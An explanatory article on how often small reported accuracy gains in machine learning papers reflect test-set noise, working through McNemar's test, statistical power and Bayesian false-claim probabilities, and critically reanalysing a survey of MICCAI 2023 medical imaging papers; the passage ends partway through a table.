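# False claims of outperformance in machine learning papers: how often small reported gains are test-set noise

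## Comparing two methods on a finite test set

Machine learning fits a computer program to examples, such as chest X-rays with their diagnoses, so that it can handle new cases of the same kind. Researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with older ones on a test set, a group of examples set aside before training. They count how many of these examples each trained model gets right, and the paper presents the method with the higher count as the better one. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, on its page for the book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, calls setting examples aside in this way the "one simple trick" that the field depends on.

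A paper claims outperformance when it states that its method is better than a rival because the method scored higher on a test set. Many such claims rest on a lead of about one percentage point over a few hundred or a few thousand cases. A different sample of cases might have put the rival ahead. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate how often the published ranking is wrong.

### What the test set stands for

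People usually test a method to learn how well it will do on future cases, such as a hospital's patients next year. The University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* therefore define the quantity of interest as the expected loss on a random future example, and treat the test score as an estimate of it. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, adds that a trained classifier does not depend on which cases are in the test set, so estimating its error rate is the ordinary problem of estimating a mean, much as in an opinion poll.

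Testing whether the gap between two methods is noise requires an assumption about the population the test questions came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Without some such assumption, the gap on those questions is a fixed number and there is nothing to test, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) points out. Sometimes that fixed gap is all that matters, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving-knowledge test whose questions are public. But most researchers want their results to hold beyond the cases they used.

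The assumption is also optimistic. Images from one hospital are at best a random sample of that hospital's patients, and the formulas in this section don't cover the further error from moving to another hospital with different scanners.

A method's true accuracy is its accuracy over all the cases in a given population. Its score on a finite test set approximates that accuracy. Test-set sampling noise is the variation in the score that comes from which cases happen to be in the test set, with the trained models held fixed. An outperformance claim is false when the claimed winner's true accuracy is no higher than its rival's.

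### Separate images and shared images

Suppose method A correctly labels 430 of 500 test images (86%), method B correctly labels 425 (85%), and a paper reports that A outperforms B. Both the test set size and the lead are typical. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, found a median test set of 500 images and a median lead of 0.01 in accuracy among classification papers at a 2023 medical imaging conference.

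Suppose first that the researchers had tested A and B on two separate samples of 500 images. The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the true value, and for a score made of right and wrong answers it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of images. That gives 1.55 points for A and 1.60 points for B. Errors from separate samples are independent, so their squares add, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.55^2 + 1.60^2}$, or about 2.2 points. A's lead of one point is less than half of that. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −3.4 to +5.4 points, which leaves plenty of room for B to be the better method. Larger benchmarks have the same trouble: according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within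 the noise.

Most papers, however, run both methods on the same images. Wang explains the advantage with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may simply have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the same ten-point gap means more. In symbols, the variance of a paired difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

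and the last term is large when the two methods find the same images hard.

To use the pairing, one has to know how the right answers overlap. Suppose they overlap like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 408 | 22 |
| **A wrong** | 17 | 53 |

The 408 images that both methods get right add equally to both scores, and the 53 that both get wrong add nothing to either. So A's lead of five images comes entirely from the 39 discordant cases, the ones that only one method gets right: 22 for A and 17 for B. The standard error of the difference is now

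$$\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{39 - \frac{5^2}{500}} \approx 0.0125,$$

or about 1.25 points. Pairing has cut the noise by more than 40% without a single extra image. The lead is still smaller than one standard error.

### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for this situation looks only at the discordant cases. If A and B were equally good, each discordant image would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. In 39 tosses the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{39}$, about 6.2. McNemar's statistic is the observed difference divided by that figure:

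$$z = \frac{22 - 17}{\sqrt{22 + 17}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{39}} \approx 0.80.$$

On the normal curve, this gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.21. If the two methods were equally good and had this many disagreements, A would lead by at least this much about one time in five.

The test comes in several versions. An exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives 0.26 here. A "mid-p" version subtracts half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.215. The choice of version hardly matters for the running example. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions over 9,595 scenarios in which the two true rates were equal. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the exact test's actual rate never passed 3.7%, so it is stricter than it needs to be. The mid-p test's rate stayed under 5% throughout. The simple formula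 above exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but its rate was never higher than 5.4%.

The number of discordant cases matters much more, and it can't be worked out from the two accuracies alone. All the rows below are consistent with one method getting 430 of 500 cases right and the other getting 425.

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the gap | McNemar's z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
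| 5 | 0 | 0.4 points | 2.24 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 17 | 1.25 points | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 75 | 70 | 2.4 points | 0.42 | 0.34 |

In the top row, A correctly classifies every image that B does, plus five more. With so few discordant cases the normal curve is only a rough guide, and the exact test gives 0.03. In the bottom row, the methods never fail on the same image, which makes the comparison noisier than one on separate samples. A reader who sees only "86%" and "85%" cannot tell which row applies, so anyone estimating the reliability of published claims from results tables must assume something about how much the two methods' errors overlap.

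These calculations also treat the 500 images as independent draws. Several scans of one patient, or several questions about one passage, carry less information than the same number of independent examples. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

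Before running an experiment, researchers can estimate how small a difference it could reliably detect. Statistical power is the probability that a significance test will find a difference when the true difference has a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference for which a comparison on a given test set reaches a chosen power, usually 80%.

Suppose A really is one point better than B and the two disagree as often as in the example. A two-sided test at the 5% level would find a significant difference in only about 12% of samples of 500 images. As Kotawala notes, 80% power requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of the 1.96 needed to reach the significance threshold and a further 0.84 so that 80% of samples exceed it. The minimum detectable effect in the example is therefore about 3.5 points. Detecting a one-point difference with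 80% power would take about 6,100 images.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, work through a similar case. They assume a true gain of two points and two models that agree on 90% of items, with only the new model right on 6% and only the old one right on 4%. Power is about 0.25 with 500 test items and close to 0.80 with 2,000. They also calculate that, with 500 items, the differences that reach significance exaggerate the true gain by a factor of 1.9 on average, because a two-point gain reaches significance only when the sample happens to favor the new model.

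A may well be one point better than B even though the test has low power, but the results on 500 images would look much the same if it were not.

### What 0.21 means, and what share of claims is false

The probability that a particular claim is false, the share of a literature's claims that are false, and a p-value are three different quantities that people easily confuse.

The p-value of 0.21 is the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as observed if every assumption of the model were correct, including the hypothesis under test. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), who give this definition in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. The model also assumes that nobody selected the result for presentation because of how it turned out, which is often doubtful for published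 comparisons.

Christodoulou and colleagues define the probability of a false claim as the probability that the second-ranked method is in truth at least as good as the first, given the results in the paper. This is a posterior probability, so it requires a prior, which is an assumption about the true difference made before seeing the results. They use a flat prior, which treats every possible division of the population among the four cells (both right, only A, only B, both wrong) as equally plausible, and then update it on the observed counts. Suppose that, in 500 cases, only A is right in 22 and only B is right in 17. The updated beliefs about these two discordant proportions then follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over proportions, with parameters 23, 18 and 463. B's proportion is at least as large as A's in about 21.5% of random draws from this distribution.

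The posterior probability (0.215) and the one-sided p-value (0.21) nearly agree because both are the area of a bell curve's tail beyond 0.8 standard errors. If the true difference is zero, observed differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard error of 1.25 points, and the p-value is the area beyond one point. Under a flat prior, the posterior distribution of the true difference is a bell curve of the same width around the observed one point, and the posterior probability is the area below zero. Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, show that the match is exact for normally distributed data with known variance, and that for right-or-wrong data the discrepancy shrinks as the sample grows. A worked binomial example in *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) gives 0.0179 for both. The two-sided p-value does not match the posterior probability;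 in the running example it is 0.42.

The match holds only under the flat prior. That prior makes a true gap of twenty points as plausible as a gap of half a point, which few people who follow a mature benchmark would accept. Suppose that true differences between new methods and their rivals cluster around zero with a standard deviation of one point. With the same data, the probability that A's claim is false rises from 0.21 to about 0.31. If the differences cluster around a one-point gain with the same spread, because researchers mostly publish real improvements, the probability falls to about 0.10. The even-handed prior is the reason the probability cannot exceed 0.5, although Christodoulou and colleagues write that this is true "by definition". A prior that gave substantial weight to exact ties could push it higher.

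One way to estimate the share of false claims in a collection of papers is to average the probability that each paper's claim is false. This expected share differs from the share of papers whose probability exceeds some cutoff. If a hundred papers had the results of the running example, all of them would exceed a 5% cutoff, but under a flat prior only about 21 of their claims would be expected to be false. The accuracy of the average also depends on the priors used to calculate the probabilities.

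Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, takes another route, which makes the extra ingredient explicit. Let $R$ be the ratio of real effects to absent ones among the hypotheses a field tests, let $\alpha$ be the significance level, and let $1-\beta$ be the power. Leaving bias aside, the share of significant findings that are true is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}.$$

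Assume a power of 0.25, from Card and colleagues' 500-item example, and a 5% significance level. If half of all new methods are real improvements ($R = 1$), 17% of the significant findings are false. If only one in five is ($R = 1/4$), 44% are. Readers cannot tell from a single paper's results table which value of $R$ applies.

Ioannidis counts only significant results as findings. A paper that claims an improvement whenever its method scores higher has in effect set $\alpha$ close to one half, because ties are rare and a method that only equals its rival will score higher about half the time. In the same example, about a third of such claims would be false with $R = 1$ and about two thirds with $R = 1/4$.

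Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, call the model's argument partly circular because its assumptions leave studies little power to provide strong evidence. They accept that a hypothesis's probability depends on much more than a p-value. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, object to treating effects as either real or absent, and simulate effects that vary continuously. For a well-powered clinical trial with even prior odds and a little bias, the share of true findings falls from 85% in the all-or-nothing model to 76% when effects follow a single bell curve around zero. They count a finding as true only if the effect exceeds a minimum size of interest, so a false claim of outperformance corresponds more closely to what they call a sign error, a published effect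 that points the wrong way. Sign errors become more common as power falls and as more of the true effects lie near zero. Both conditions largely hold on a benchmark where rival methods differ by a fraction of a point.

Factors other than sampling noise can also make the worse method score higher. Retraining a method with a different random seed produces a different model with a different score. When researchers try many variants on the test set and report the best one, its score can reflect luck as well as real gains. An ordinary method can also look like an advance if the researchers ran its rival with poor settings. McNemar's test and the flat-prior calculation take the two trained models and their scores as given, so neither accounts for these problems.

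## Image classification papers at a 2023 medical imaging conference

The 500 images and the one-point lead in the running example come from a survey of papers at the 2023 meeting of MICCAI (Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention), a yearly conference on methods for analysing medical images. Christodoulou and colleagues surveyed papers on classification, in which a method gives each image a label, such as a diagnosis, and segmentation, in which it marks out a region, such as a tumour.

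### What the papers claimed and reported

The team excluded 7 of 133 classification papers and 31 of 252 segmentation papers as out of scope, which left 126 and 221, or 347 in all. Twelve researchers read the classification papers and thirteen read the segmentation papers. Two people independently extracted the data from each paper, and two more researchers joined the discussion to settle any disagreements. They recorded whether each paper claimed outperformance, how it split its data, which scores it reported, and whether it gave any indication of their uncertainty.

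More than 80% of the papers claimed that their new method outperformed earlier ones. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers backed this with a significance test. Over half gave no measure of uncertainty.

Among the classification papers that reported any uncertainty, the most common measure was a standard deviation, but none gave one over an independent test set. Some researchers computed it across the rounds of a cross-validation, which splits a dataset into several parts and uses each in turn as the test set. The rounds share much of their training data, so the spread between their scores is a biased estimate of sampling noise. Others computed it across different training configurations or did not make clear how they computed it. Confidence intervals appeared in 12% of the classification papers that reported any uncertainty. They were rarer still in segmentation,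 where *Confidence Intervals Uncovered* (2024), an earlier paper by Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, found them in one of 221 papers.

A missing standard deviation matters little for accuracy, because readers can calculate each score's standard error from the accuracy and the number of test images. The overlap between the two methods' errors is harder to recover.

### From 126 papers to 43

To calculate the probability that a paper's claim was false, Christodoulou and colleagues needed the accuracies of at least two methods, the size of the test set, and a test set separate from the training data. They also excluded the 7% of classification papers whose scores appeared only in figures or supplements. This left 43 of the 126 papers to analyse.

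The 83 excluded papers may differ from these. Accuracy was the most common score, but only 72% of the classification papers reported it. Many reported the area under the curve, which measures how reliably a method ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, and the analysis left out papers that gave this score without accuracy. It also left out papers that relied on cross-validation alone. Researchers often use cross-validation when they have little data, so the excluded papers may well include some of the noisiest comparisons. A paper that doesn't state the size of its test set gives no reason for confidence either. But nobody has calculated the probabilities for the excluded papers, and leaving them out could have biased the results in either direction.

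Of the 43 papers, 37 (86%) had a probability of a false claim above 5%, and 25 (58%) had one above 30%. The 86% is the share of papers above the 5% cutoff, not the share of claims that are false.

Comparing the winner with the runner-up is a strict test, because a new method may clearly outperform every other rival and still fail it. But the calculation leaves out the third and fourth methods, either of which might also be as good as the winner.

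### Deriving the probability of a false claim

The calculation starts from the same table of overlapping results as McNemar's test, but now with proportions of the whole population of cases in place of counts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | $p_3$ | $p_1$ |
| **A wrong** | $p_2$ | $p_4$ |

A's true accuracy is $p_3 + p_1$ and B's is $p_3 + p_2$, where $p_3$ is the probability that both are right. Since $p_3$ cancels, the claim that A outperforms B is false exactly when $p_1 \le p_2$.

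Let $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ be the matching counts in a test set of $n$ images. If the images are independent draws from the population, the probability of seeing these counts follows the multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial from two outcomes to several:

$$P(x \mid p) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{4} p_i^{\,x_i}.$$

The omitted factor counts the possible orders of the images and does not depend on the proportions.

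The flat prior is a Dirichlet distribution with all four parameters equal to 1. Because this prior is constant, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, which makes it a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $x_1+1$, $x_2+1$, $x_3+1$ and $x_4+1$. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding one imaginary image to each cell of the table.

Since only $p_1$ and $p_2$ matter, the other two cells can be merged and their parameters added:

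$$(p_1,\; p_2,\; p_3+p_4) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(x_1+1,\; x_2+1,\; n-x_1-x_2+2).$$

For 22 and 17 discordant cases in 500, this is the distribution with parameters 23, 18 and 463 from the previous section.

The remaining integral has an exact solution, although Christodoulou and colleagues write that it has no analytical one and estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw many random pairs $(p_1, p_2)$ from the distribution and count how often $p_1 \le p_2$. This works well, and with 10,000 draws the typical error in the running example would be about 0.004. But the exact solution makes the estimate much easier to understand.

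Write $s = p_1 + p_2$ for the proportion of discordant cases in the population, and $r = p_1/(p_1+p_2)$ for the part of them that A gets right. Changing variables from $(p_1, p_2)$ to $(r, s)$ brings in a factor of $s$, and the posterior density becomes proportional to

$$r^{x_1}(1-r)^{x_2} \;\times\; s^{x_1+x_2+1}(1-s)^{n-x_1-x_2+1}.$$

The first factor contains only $r$ and the second only $s$, so $r$ and $s$ are independent. The first factor is the density of a Beta distribution with parameters $x_1+1$ and $x_2+1$, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion. A's claim is false when $r \le \tfrac12$.

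A Beta distribution with whole-number parameters has a link to coin tosses. Scatter $x_1+x_2+1$ points at random between 0 and 1. The position of point number $x_1+1$, counting from the left, follows this same Beta distribution. It lies below one half exactly when at least $x_1+1$ of the points do, and each point has an even chance of landing there. By symmetry, the probability of a false claim is therefore

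$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{1}{2^{\,x_1+x_2+1}} \sum_{j=0}^{x_2} \binom{x_1+x_2+1}{j}.$$

It is the probability of getting at most $x_2$ heads from a fair coin when the number of tosses is one more than the number of discordant cases. In the running example, the probability of at most 17 heads in 40 tosses is 0.2148.

The formula doesn't include the size of the test set, so a 22 to 17 split of the discordant cases gives the same probability whether the test set holds 500 images or 50,000. A larger test set helps only because it usually contains more discordant cases, which make a real difference between the methods easier to detect.

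The formula is also the one-sided mid-p version of McNemar's test. If the $x_1+x_2$ tosses other than the extra one contain $x_1+1$ or more results for A, they favour A at least as strongly as the data, whatever the extra toss gives. If they contain exactly $x_1$, the outcome depends on the extra toss, which favours A half the time. The result is the exact p-value minus half the probability of the observed split, which is the mid-p value. This is why both came to 0.215 in the previous section.

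Readers who distrust flat priors can interpret the survey's main result without them. Under the overlaps that Christodoulou and colleagues assumed, about 86% of the leads would not be statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided mid-p McNemar test.

### The missing number and how the survey filled it

Everything now depends on the discordant counts, which the reported accuracies alone do not fix. They follow once one knows the model congruence $c$, which for classification is the share of test images that both methods get right:

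$$x_1 = n(\hat p_A - c), \qquad x_2 = n(\hat p_B - c),$$

where $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the reported accuracies.

Christodoulou and colleagues ran an experiment to find plausible values for $c$. They applied five neural network architectures to each of 12 medical imaging tasks and measured how often two networks were both right. The tasks covered eight kinds of image, including X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound and photographs of the retina, and the median test set had 304 images. The median congruence was 0.67, with a quarter of the values below 0.47 and a quarter above 0.83. They used 0.67 for the main estimate and the two quartiles to check how much that estimate depended on $c$.

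The accuracies of two methods limit their congruence $c$, the share of images that both classify correctly. Both methods cannot be right more often than the less accurate one is, so $c$ is at most $\min(\hat p_A, \hat p_B)$. It is also at least $\hat p_A + \hat p_B - 1$. For example, if A fails on 14% of images and B on 15%, they fail on at most 29% between them, so both are right on at least 71%. When the assumed congruence fell outside these limits, the team replaced it with the nearest limit.

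This adjustment determines the main estimate for many papers. In the running example, 0.67 is below the lower limit of 0.71, so the rule raises it to 0.71, or 355 images. That leaves 75 images that only A gets right, 70 that only B gets right, and none that both get wrong. Whenever the two accuracies average more than 0.835, the main estimate likewise assumes that the two methods never fail on the same image. This assumption gives the largest possible number of discordant cases, and so the noisiest comparison.

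The rule is based on A and B disagreeing on 145 of the 500 images, which is unlikely for real methods. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 124. To reach 145, B would have to do better than usual on the images where A fails, but a blurred scan or an ambiguous lesion would probably cause trouble for both.

The table shows what the rule gives for four pairs of accuracies. In each row, A leads by five images out of 500.

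| Accuracy of A and B | Assumed congruence 0.47 | Assumed congruence 0.67 | Assumed congruence 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% and 65% | 0.36 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 75% and 74% | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| 86% and 85% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 95% and 94% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, all three assumed values are below the lower limit of 0.89, so the rule replaces each with 0.89. All three fall below the limit whenever a paper's average accuracy exceeds 0.915, and the sensitivity check then gives the same result three times, however uncertain the overlap is.

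The first row shows the opposite error. Two methods with accuracies of 66% and 65% can't both be right on 67% of images, so the rule lowers the congruence to 65%. This implies that B is never right where A is wrong, so A alone is right on five images and B alone on none. The estimated probability of a false claim is then 1 in 64, or about 0.016, whereas it would be about 0.37 if the two methods' errors were independent. Under the main estimate, any lead of four or more images counts as safe whenever the runner-up's accuracy is below 67%, even on a test set of thousands.

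Both errors arise because the share of images that two methods both classify correctly depends heavily on their accuracies, so a value measured on one set of tasks does not apply to papers on easier or harder tasks. Reusing the correlation between the two methods' errors would probably have worked better, because it adjusts for the accuracies.

### How much the overlap matters

The next table shows the running example for several overlaps. In every row, A gets 430 of the 500 images right and B gets 425.

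| Only A right | Only B right | Share of images on which they disagree | Correlation between errors | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 70 | 29% | −0.17 | 0.34 |
| 22 | 17 | 7.8% | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.0% | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.94 | 0.035 |

The survey's main estimate corresponds to the first row, and the probability drops below 5% only in the last. A split of 7 to 2 still gives 0.055, so the paper avoids the flag only if the two methods disagree on seven images or fewer. That could happen if A were a slightly altered copy of B, but it is unlikely if the two were designed separately. A paper with the survey's median lead and median test set, and with accuracies like these, would therefore be flagged at the 5% level under almost any realistic overlap.

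A's claim exceeds the 30% cutoff only if A and B disagree on at least 91 of the 500 images, or about 18%. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors would bring the probability below 30%. In the worked example described earlier, Card and colleagues assumed that two language models disagree on 10% of items, and that rate would put the probability for A's claim at about 0.24. Even the survey's own upper quartile lowers this paper's probability from 0.34 to 0.16. It is hard to say how many of the 25 papers above 30% would stay there with realistic overlaps, but the number could be much smaller.

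The median paper is a composite, since the median lead and the median test set size may come from different papers, and the accuracies of 86% and 85% are only an illustration. For papers with larger leads or larger test sets, the assumed overlap can determine even whether the paper gets the 5% flag. The mean lead in the survey was 0.02, twice the median. A lead of that size on 500 images is flagged if the methods disagree on more than about 7% of images.

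Test set size has a similar effect on the probability of a false claim. If the methods never fail together, as the survey's rule assumes, a one-point lead at the accuracies of the running example needs about 7,800 test images to bring that probability down to 5%. If the methods disagree on 7.8% of images, about 2,100 are enough. With 5,000 test images, the probability is about 9.5% under the survey's rule and about 0.6% with the smaller disagreement.

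Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that supporting a gain of 0.01 would require a test set about eight times the present size. Eight times the median is 4,000 images, which for a one-point lead corresponds to two methods disagreeing on about 15% of images. That is a reasonable middle value, although comparing two methods that make very similar errors would require fewer images.

### How far the 86% can be trusted

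The team argues that their result is robust because they measured congruence on a varied set of tasks instead of guessing it, and repeated the calculation with a low and a high value. The variety of tasks is a strength. The repetition adds less support than it appears to because, as explained above, some or all of the three values become the same in papers with high accuracies.

The small size of the leads is a better argument for the 86% figure. Half of the leads are about one point or less, and half of the test sets have about 500 images or fewer. A one-point lead on 500 images is a difference of five images, and hardly any pattern of errors would make that convincing evidence that one method is better. The rule wrongly flags some accurate methods with large test sets, and it fails to flag methods with accuracies below 0.67 that probably deserve it. These errors may partly cancel, but there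 is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

Outsiders can't check how many papers fall into each group. Christodoulou and colleagues keep the data on individual papers private, with access on reasonable request, because publishing it could damage the reputations of the papers' authors. An anonymous table of accuracies, leads and test set sizes would be enough for others to redo the calculation with different overlaps.

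The small number of papers adds further uncertainty. If the 43 papers were a random sample from a larger literature, the 95% confidence interval would be about 73% to 93% for the share above the 5% cutoff and about 43% to 72% for the share above 30%. These intervals reflect only sampling error, not the uncertainty about congruence, which affects each paper's probability, or any difference between these papers and the 83 that the team could not analyse.

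Even the lower end of the first interval is high, so it seems safe to conclude that most of these classification papers did not provide enough evidence, by the usual 5% standard, that their best method was better than the runner-up. The survey gives much weaker support for the idea that most of the claims were about as likely to be wrong as right.

### Checking a single paper with Claims Reloaded

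Researchers comparing their own methods don't need to assume a congruence, because they have the results for every image. The same team has built an online tool, Claims Reloaded, that estimates the probability of a false claim for one comparison at a time. It has separate workflows for researchers and reviewers.

Researchers upload a table with one row per test case to Claims Reloaded's *False claims estimator*. For a classification task, the table should contain the correct label and the label that each method assigned. Anyone can count the discordant cases directly from these columns, which solves the problem of the missing overlap. The tool handles tasks with two or more labels, but accuracy is the only classification score it supports.

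A reviewer usually has only the paper, and enters its reported figures into Claims Reloaded by hand. The formula on the tool's *How does it work?* page is the one derived above, and the tool solves its integral by random sampling. According to that page, values under 0.05 are "often considered 'robust'", though the threshold depends on the context. The *Publication and Citation* page gives the May 2025 preprint of the survey behind the tool as the work to cite, and lists no journal version.

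Reviewers can avoid assuming a congruence by calculating the probability of a false claim at both extremes of overlap. If B is never right where A is wrong, the probability is (1/2)^(n+1), where n is A's lead in images. A lead of three images or fewer gives at least 0.0625, so the claim is flagged whatever the overlap. If the two methods never fail on the same image, a lead of about 20 images, or four points, still brings the probability below 5% on 500 images with accuracies around 85%. For leads between these limits, the reported accuracies aren't enough to decide whether to flag the claim. In the running example, where A leads by five images, the probability could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.34, and a reviewer who wants a narrower range has to ask the authors for their image-by-image results.

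## Image segmentation papers at the same conference

Most segmentation papers in the survey evaluated methods by Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference regions, divided by the sum of their areas. The score ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and papers report its mean over the test images.

Christodoulou and colleagues could calculate a probability of a false claim for 131 of the 221 segmentation papers (59%, against 34% in classification), partly because 95% of the segmentation papers reported Dice scores. The probability was above 5% in 53% of the 131 papers and above 30% in 25% of them, compared with 86% and 58% in classification. These shares were lower even though the segmentation papers had much smaller test sets, with a median of 62 images and a middle half between 25 and 223. The median lead was again 0.01.

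These two percentages limit the expected share of false claims. About 47% of the papers had a probability of a false claim below 5%, 28% had a probability between 5% and 30%, and 25% had a probability between 30% and the maximum of 50%. The average is therefore between about 9% and 23%, so even if all the survey's assumptions hold, we should expect at least three quarters of these claims to be true.

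Some of the 131 papers had only one held-out set, which their authors may also have used to choose between versions of their own method. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues' *Confidence intervals uncovered* had excluded papers with only a random train/test split for this reason, which left 77 papers.

### From per-image differences to a t distribution

Let $d_i$ be A's Dice score on image $i$ minus B's, and let $\mu$ be the mean of these differences over the whole population of images. The claim that A outperforms B is false if $\mu$ is zero or less.

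Christodoulou and colleagues assume that the two scores on an image follow a joint normal distribution. It is not enough for each method's scores to be normal separately, because the two are correlated and their difference might then have some other shape. Under joint normality the differences are normal too, with mean $\mu$ and some variance $\sigma^2$. If the $n$ images are independent, the likelihood is

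$$p(d \mid \mu, \sigma^2) \;\propto\; \sigma^{-n} \exp\left(-\frac{(n-1)s^2 + n(\mu-\bar d)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\bar d$ is the observed lead and $s$ is the standard deviation of the observed differences.

The prior is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. It is flat in $\mu$, so it favours neither method, and it gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of the variance. Multiplying the likelihood by this prior changes the likelihood's factor of $\sigma^{-n}$ to $\sigma^{-n-2}$.

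Since only $\mu$ matters for the claim, the next step is to integrate over $\sigma^2$. Write $Q = (n-1)s^2 + n(\mu-\bar d)^2$ and substitute $z = Q/2\sigma^2$. The integral becomes $Q^{-n/2}$ times a constant that doesn't involve $\mu$, which gives

$$p(\mu \mid d) \;\propto\; \left[1 + \frac{n(\mu-\bar d)^2}{(n-1)s^2}\right]^{-n/2}.$$

This is a Student t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, centred on the observed lead and with a scale of $s/\sqrt n$. It looks like a normal curve with heavier tails, which allow for the fact that $s$ is itself an estimate. The probability of a false claim is the area below zero:

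$$P(\text{false}) = F_{n-1}\left(-\frac{\bar d\,\sqrt n}{s}\right),$$

where $F_{n-1}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard t distribution.

The result equals the one-sided p-value of a paired t-test, so 53% is also the share of papers whose lead would not be significant at the 5% level in that test.

A results table gives the lead, and usually the number of images, but not $s$. The survey rebuilds it from the spread of each method's scores:

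$$s^2 \approx s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' Dice scores across images, and $r$ is the correlation between those scores. This correlation is the segmentation version of model congruence, and it is high when both methods do well and badly on the same images. The papers rarely reported any of these three numbers.

### Estimating the spread from the mean

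Only five of the segmentation papers reported a standard deviation over an independent test set. For the others, the survey estimated it with a method from the 2024 paper, which relies on Dice scores never exceeding 1. If a segmentation method's mean score is 0.95, most of its scores must be close together, whereas a mean of 0.7 allows some to be very low.

To measure the relationship, the team used results from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a contest in which 19 methods competed on 10 tasks in different parts of the body. They fitted a curve to 189 pairs of means and standard deviations:

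$$\log(\mathrm{SD}) = 2.0310 + 0.0726\,D - 0.0008\,D^2,$$

where $D$ is the mean Dice score and both it and the standard deviation are in percent. The table applies the curve to a lead of 0.01 on 62 images, with the survey's main value of 0.67 for the correlation.

| Mean Dice score | Estimated standard deviation | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.196 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.152 | 0.26 |
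| 0.85 | 0.113 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.080 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.055 | 0.04 |

So the same lead is much better evidence on an easy task than on a hard one. These figures are approximate because the last coefficient has only one significant digit, and rounding alone could shift the standard deviations by about a third.

Christodoulou and colleagues checked the curve on 56 earlier contests, with 213 methods and 124 tasks. For test sets of more than 20 images, confidence interval widths calculated from the curve differed from those calculated from the real scores by a median of only 0.0024, but the upper quartile of the difference was 0.042, which is more than the width of a typical interval in the 77 papers. The curve seems to work well on average but could be badly wrong for a particular paper. In the later survey, they repeated the calculation with low and high values for the standard deviation,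 and most of the conclusions held.

The survey does not state a typical standard deviation. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a paper mainly about variation between training runs, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) searched for the single value that best reproduced the survey's results and found 0.197. That value corresponds to a mean Dice score of about 0.75 on the curve above. With this standard deviation, 62 images, a lead of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.67, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.160, the standard error of the lead is 0.020, and the probability of a false claim is 0.31.

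The composite makes the median paper look worse than the survey's own results do. If 53% of papers are above 5%, the median paper is only just above 5%, and at most a quarter of the papers reach 0.31. The composite combines medians from different papers, and 0.197 is probably too large for many of them.

The 2024 paper supports this reading. The median width of the 95% confidence interval around the winner's mean was 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 0.0075. With a correlation of 0.67, the standard error of the lead would be about 0.006, and a lead of 0.01 would have a probability of almost exactly 5%.

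The 2024 paper also reports that the runner-up's mean lay inside the winner's confidence interval in 65% of the 77 papers. This check is cruder because it ignores that both methods ran on the same images. At a correlation of 0.67 between the two methods, a lead that just reaches the edge of the interval already has a probability of a false claim below 1%.

### Rival teams and modified baselines

The correlation also comes from the Decathlon. Christodoulou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.67 between the Dice scores of pairs of the 19 entrants, with quartiles of 0.44 and 0.82. The next table shows what different correlations would mean for the composite paper, with 62 images, a lead of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.197 for each method.

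| Correlation | Standard deviation of the differences | Probability of a false claim | Images needed to reach 5% |
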